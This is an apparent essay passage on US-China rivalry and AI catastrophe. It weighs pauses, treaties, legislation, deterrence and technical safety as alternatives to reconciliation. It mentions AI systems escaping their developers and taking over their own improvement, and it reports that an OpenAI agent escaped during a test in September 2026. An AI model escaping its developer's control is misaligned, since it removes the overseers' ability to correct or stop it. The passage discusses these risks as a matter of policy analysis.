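Finally, peace between governments wouldn't stop companies from racing or terrorists from attacking. The American labs compete mainly with each other, and as the leaders advance, others can more easily copy what they did a year or two earlier. If the US government were less afraid of China, it would at least have one less excuse for not regulating its companies, and if the two governments shared intelligence, they would have a better chance of catching a terrorist group. But both governments would still have to act, and it isn't obvious that Congress would.

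### Whether the world could avoid catastrophe without reconciliation

The strong claim is that only reconciliation will prevent a catastrophe. We can test this by assuming the rivalry continues for decades and asking what else might prevent one.

*Technical safety* could be enough by itself if it were fairly easy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trains it, how well people can see what it is doing inside, and whether the developer holds it back when something looks wrong, so AI carries no fixed chance of disaster. If careful methods were easy to adopt, hostile states would use them out of self-interest, but nobody knows whether they will be. Two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei had argued that safety work couldn't keep up unless companies slowed down.

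*One side's restraint* can gain only a little time. In Gan's model, a leader that pauses alone has at most 12 months. The benefit depends heavily on what the rival does with the leader's discoveries. A one-year pause by the leader leaves a 94% chance of catastrophe if the danger continues until both countries finish, and a 47% chance if the follower adopts half of the leader's progress in safety. This supports the view of Rendall and colleagues that even one country's research can make everyone safer if it publishes the results.

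Laws can also impose restraint. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's proposals for American legislation, which include outside testing and a speed limit to keep AI from taking over its own improvement entirely. Such laws would reduce the danger from American labs whatever China did, and would give American negotiators something to offer.

A country could also try to reassure its rival without a treaty. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers whether a government could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the instructions that govern its AI. But training doesn't always make models follow their instructions, and a foreign government would have no good way to check whether they do.

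Deterrence has kept nuclear powers from attacking each other, and it may continue to. It doesn't protect against an AI system that escapes from its developer, because the system has no cities that a rival could threaten and the developer didn't intend the escape.

Narrow treaties look more promising than restraint by one side, since they can lengthen a pause without changing what the two countries think of each other. In Gan's example, a pause could last roughly a year and a half, or longer if monitoring gets cheaper. That may or may not be long enough to solve a well-defined safety problem.

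The strong claim is true only if all four of these fail. If each had an independent one-in-five chance of being enough, the chance that at least one would be enough is 59%. But they aren't independent. If AI turns out to be extremely hard to control, technical safety fails, a short pause achieves little and a narrow treaty runs out too soon. Because the four would mostly fail together, the chance that at least one is enough would be lower than 59%, but still at least the 20% for any one alone.

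The strong claim could be nearly true if safety takes many years of work, a short lead gives lasting dominance, the two countries are almost level, and monitoring stays expensive. In Gan's model, countries in that position can't sustain even a brief agreement unless they care less about dominating each other. People have good reason to think reconciliation necessary if they believe all four conditions hold, and less reason if they doubt any of them. The evidence currently doesn't settle any of the four.

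Even then, reconciliation may take too long to rely on. Rivals have usually taken years or decades to stop expecting war with each other. If dangerous AI arrives within a few years, the United States and China would need safety research, contact during crises and narrow agreements in order to survive long enough to reconcile.

### Whether catastrophe could happen despite reconciliation

OpenAI's agent escaped in September 2026 when the company's precautions failed during a test of a powerful system. Rivalry between governments was not the obvious cause. The same thing could happen if the United States and China were as friendly as Britain and France, and a worse failure could harm everyone. Companies in the two countries would still compete for customers, perhaps harder if trade barriers fell.

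Reconciliation could also add some risks. If the two countries relied on one joint project, an error in its safety methods would affect both, and no independent team would be there to notice it. Open scientific exchange would spread dangerous techniques as well as safe ones. Better relations would not make a terrorist group less determined to release an engineered disease, although the two governments could respond faster and would be less likely to blame each other.

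Reconciliation between the US and China would almost entirely remove some dangers, including a war over Taiwan and a preventive attack on a rival's data centres, and would make others easier to manage. But the two governments could be on friendly terms and still allow a company to build an AI system that nobody can control. Each could also decide to stop such a project while relations remained hostile.
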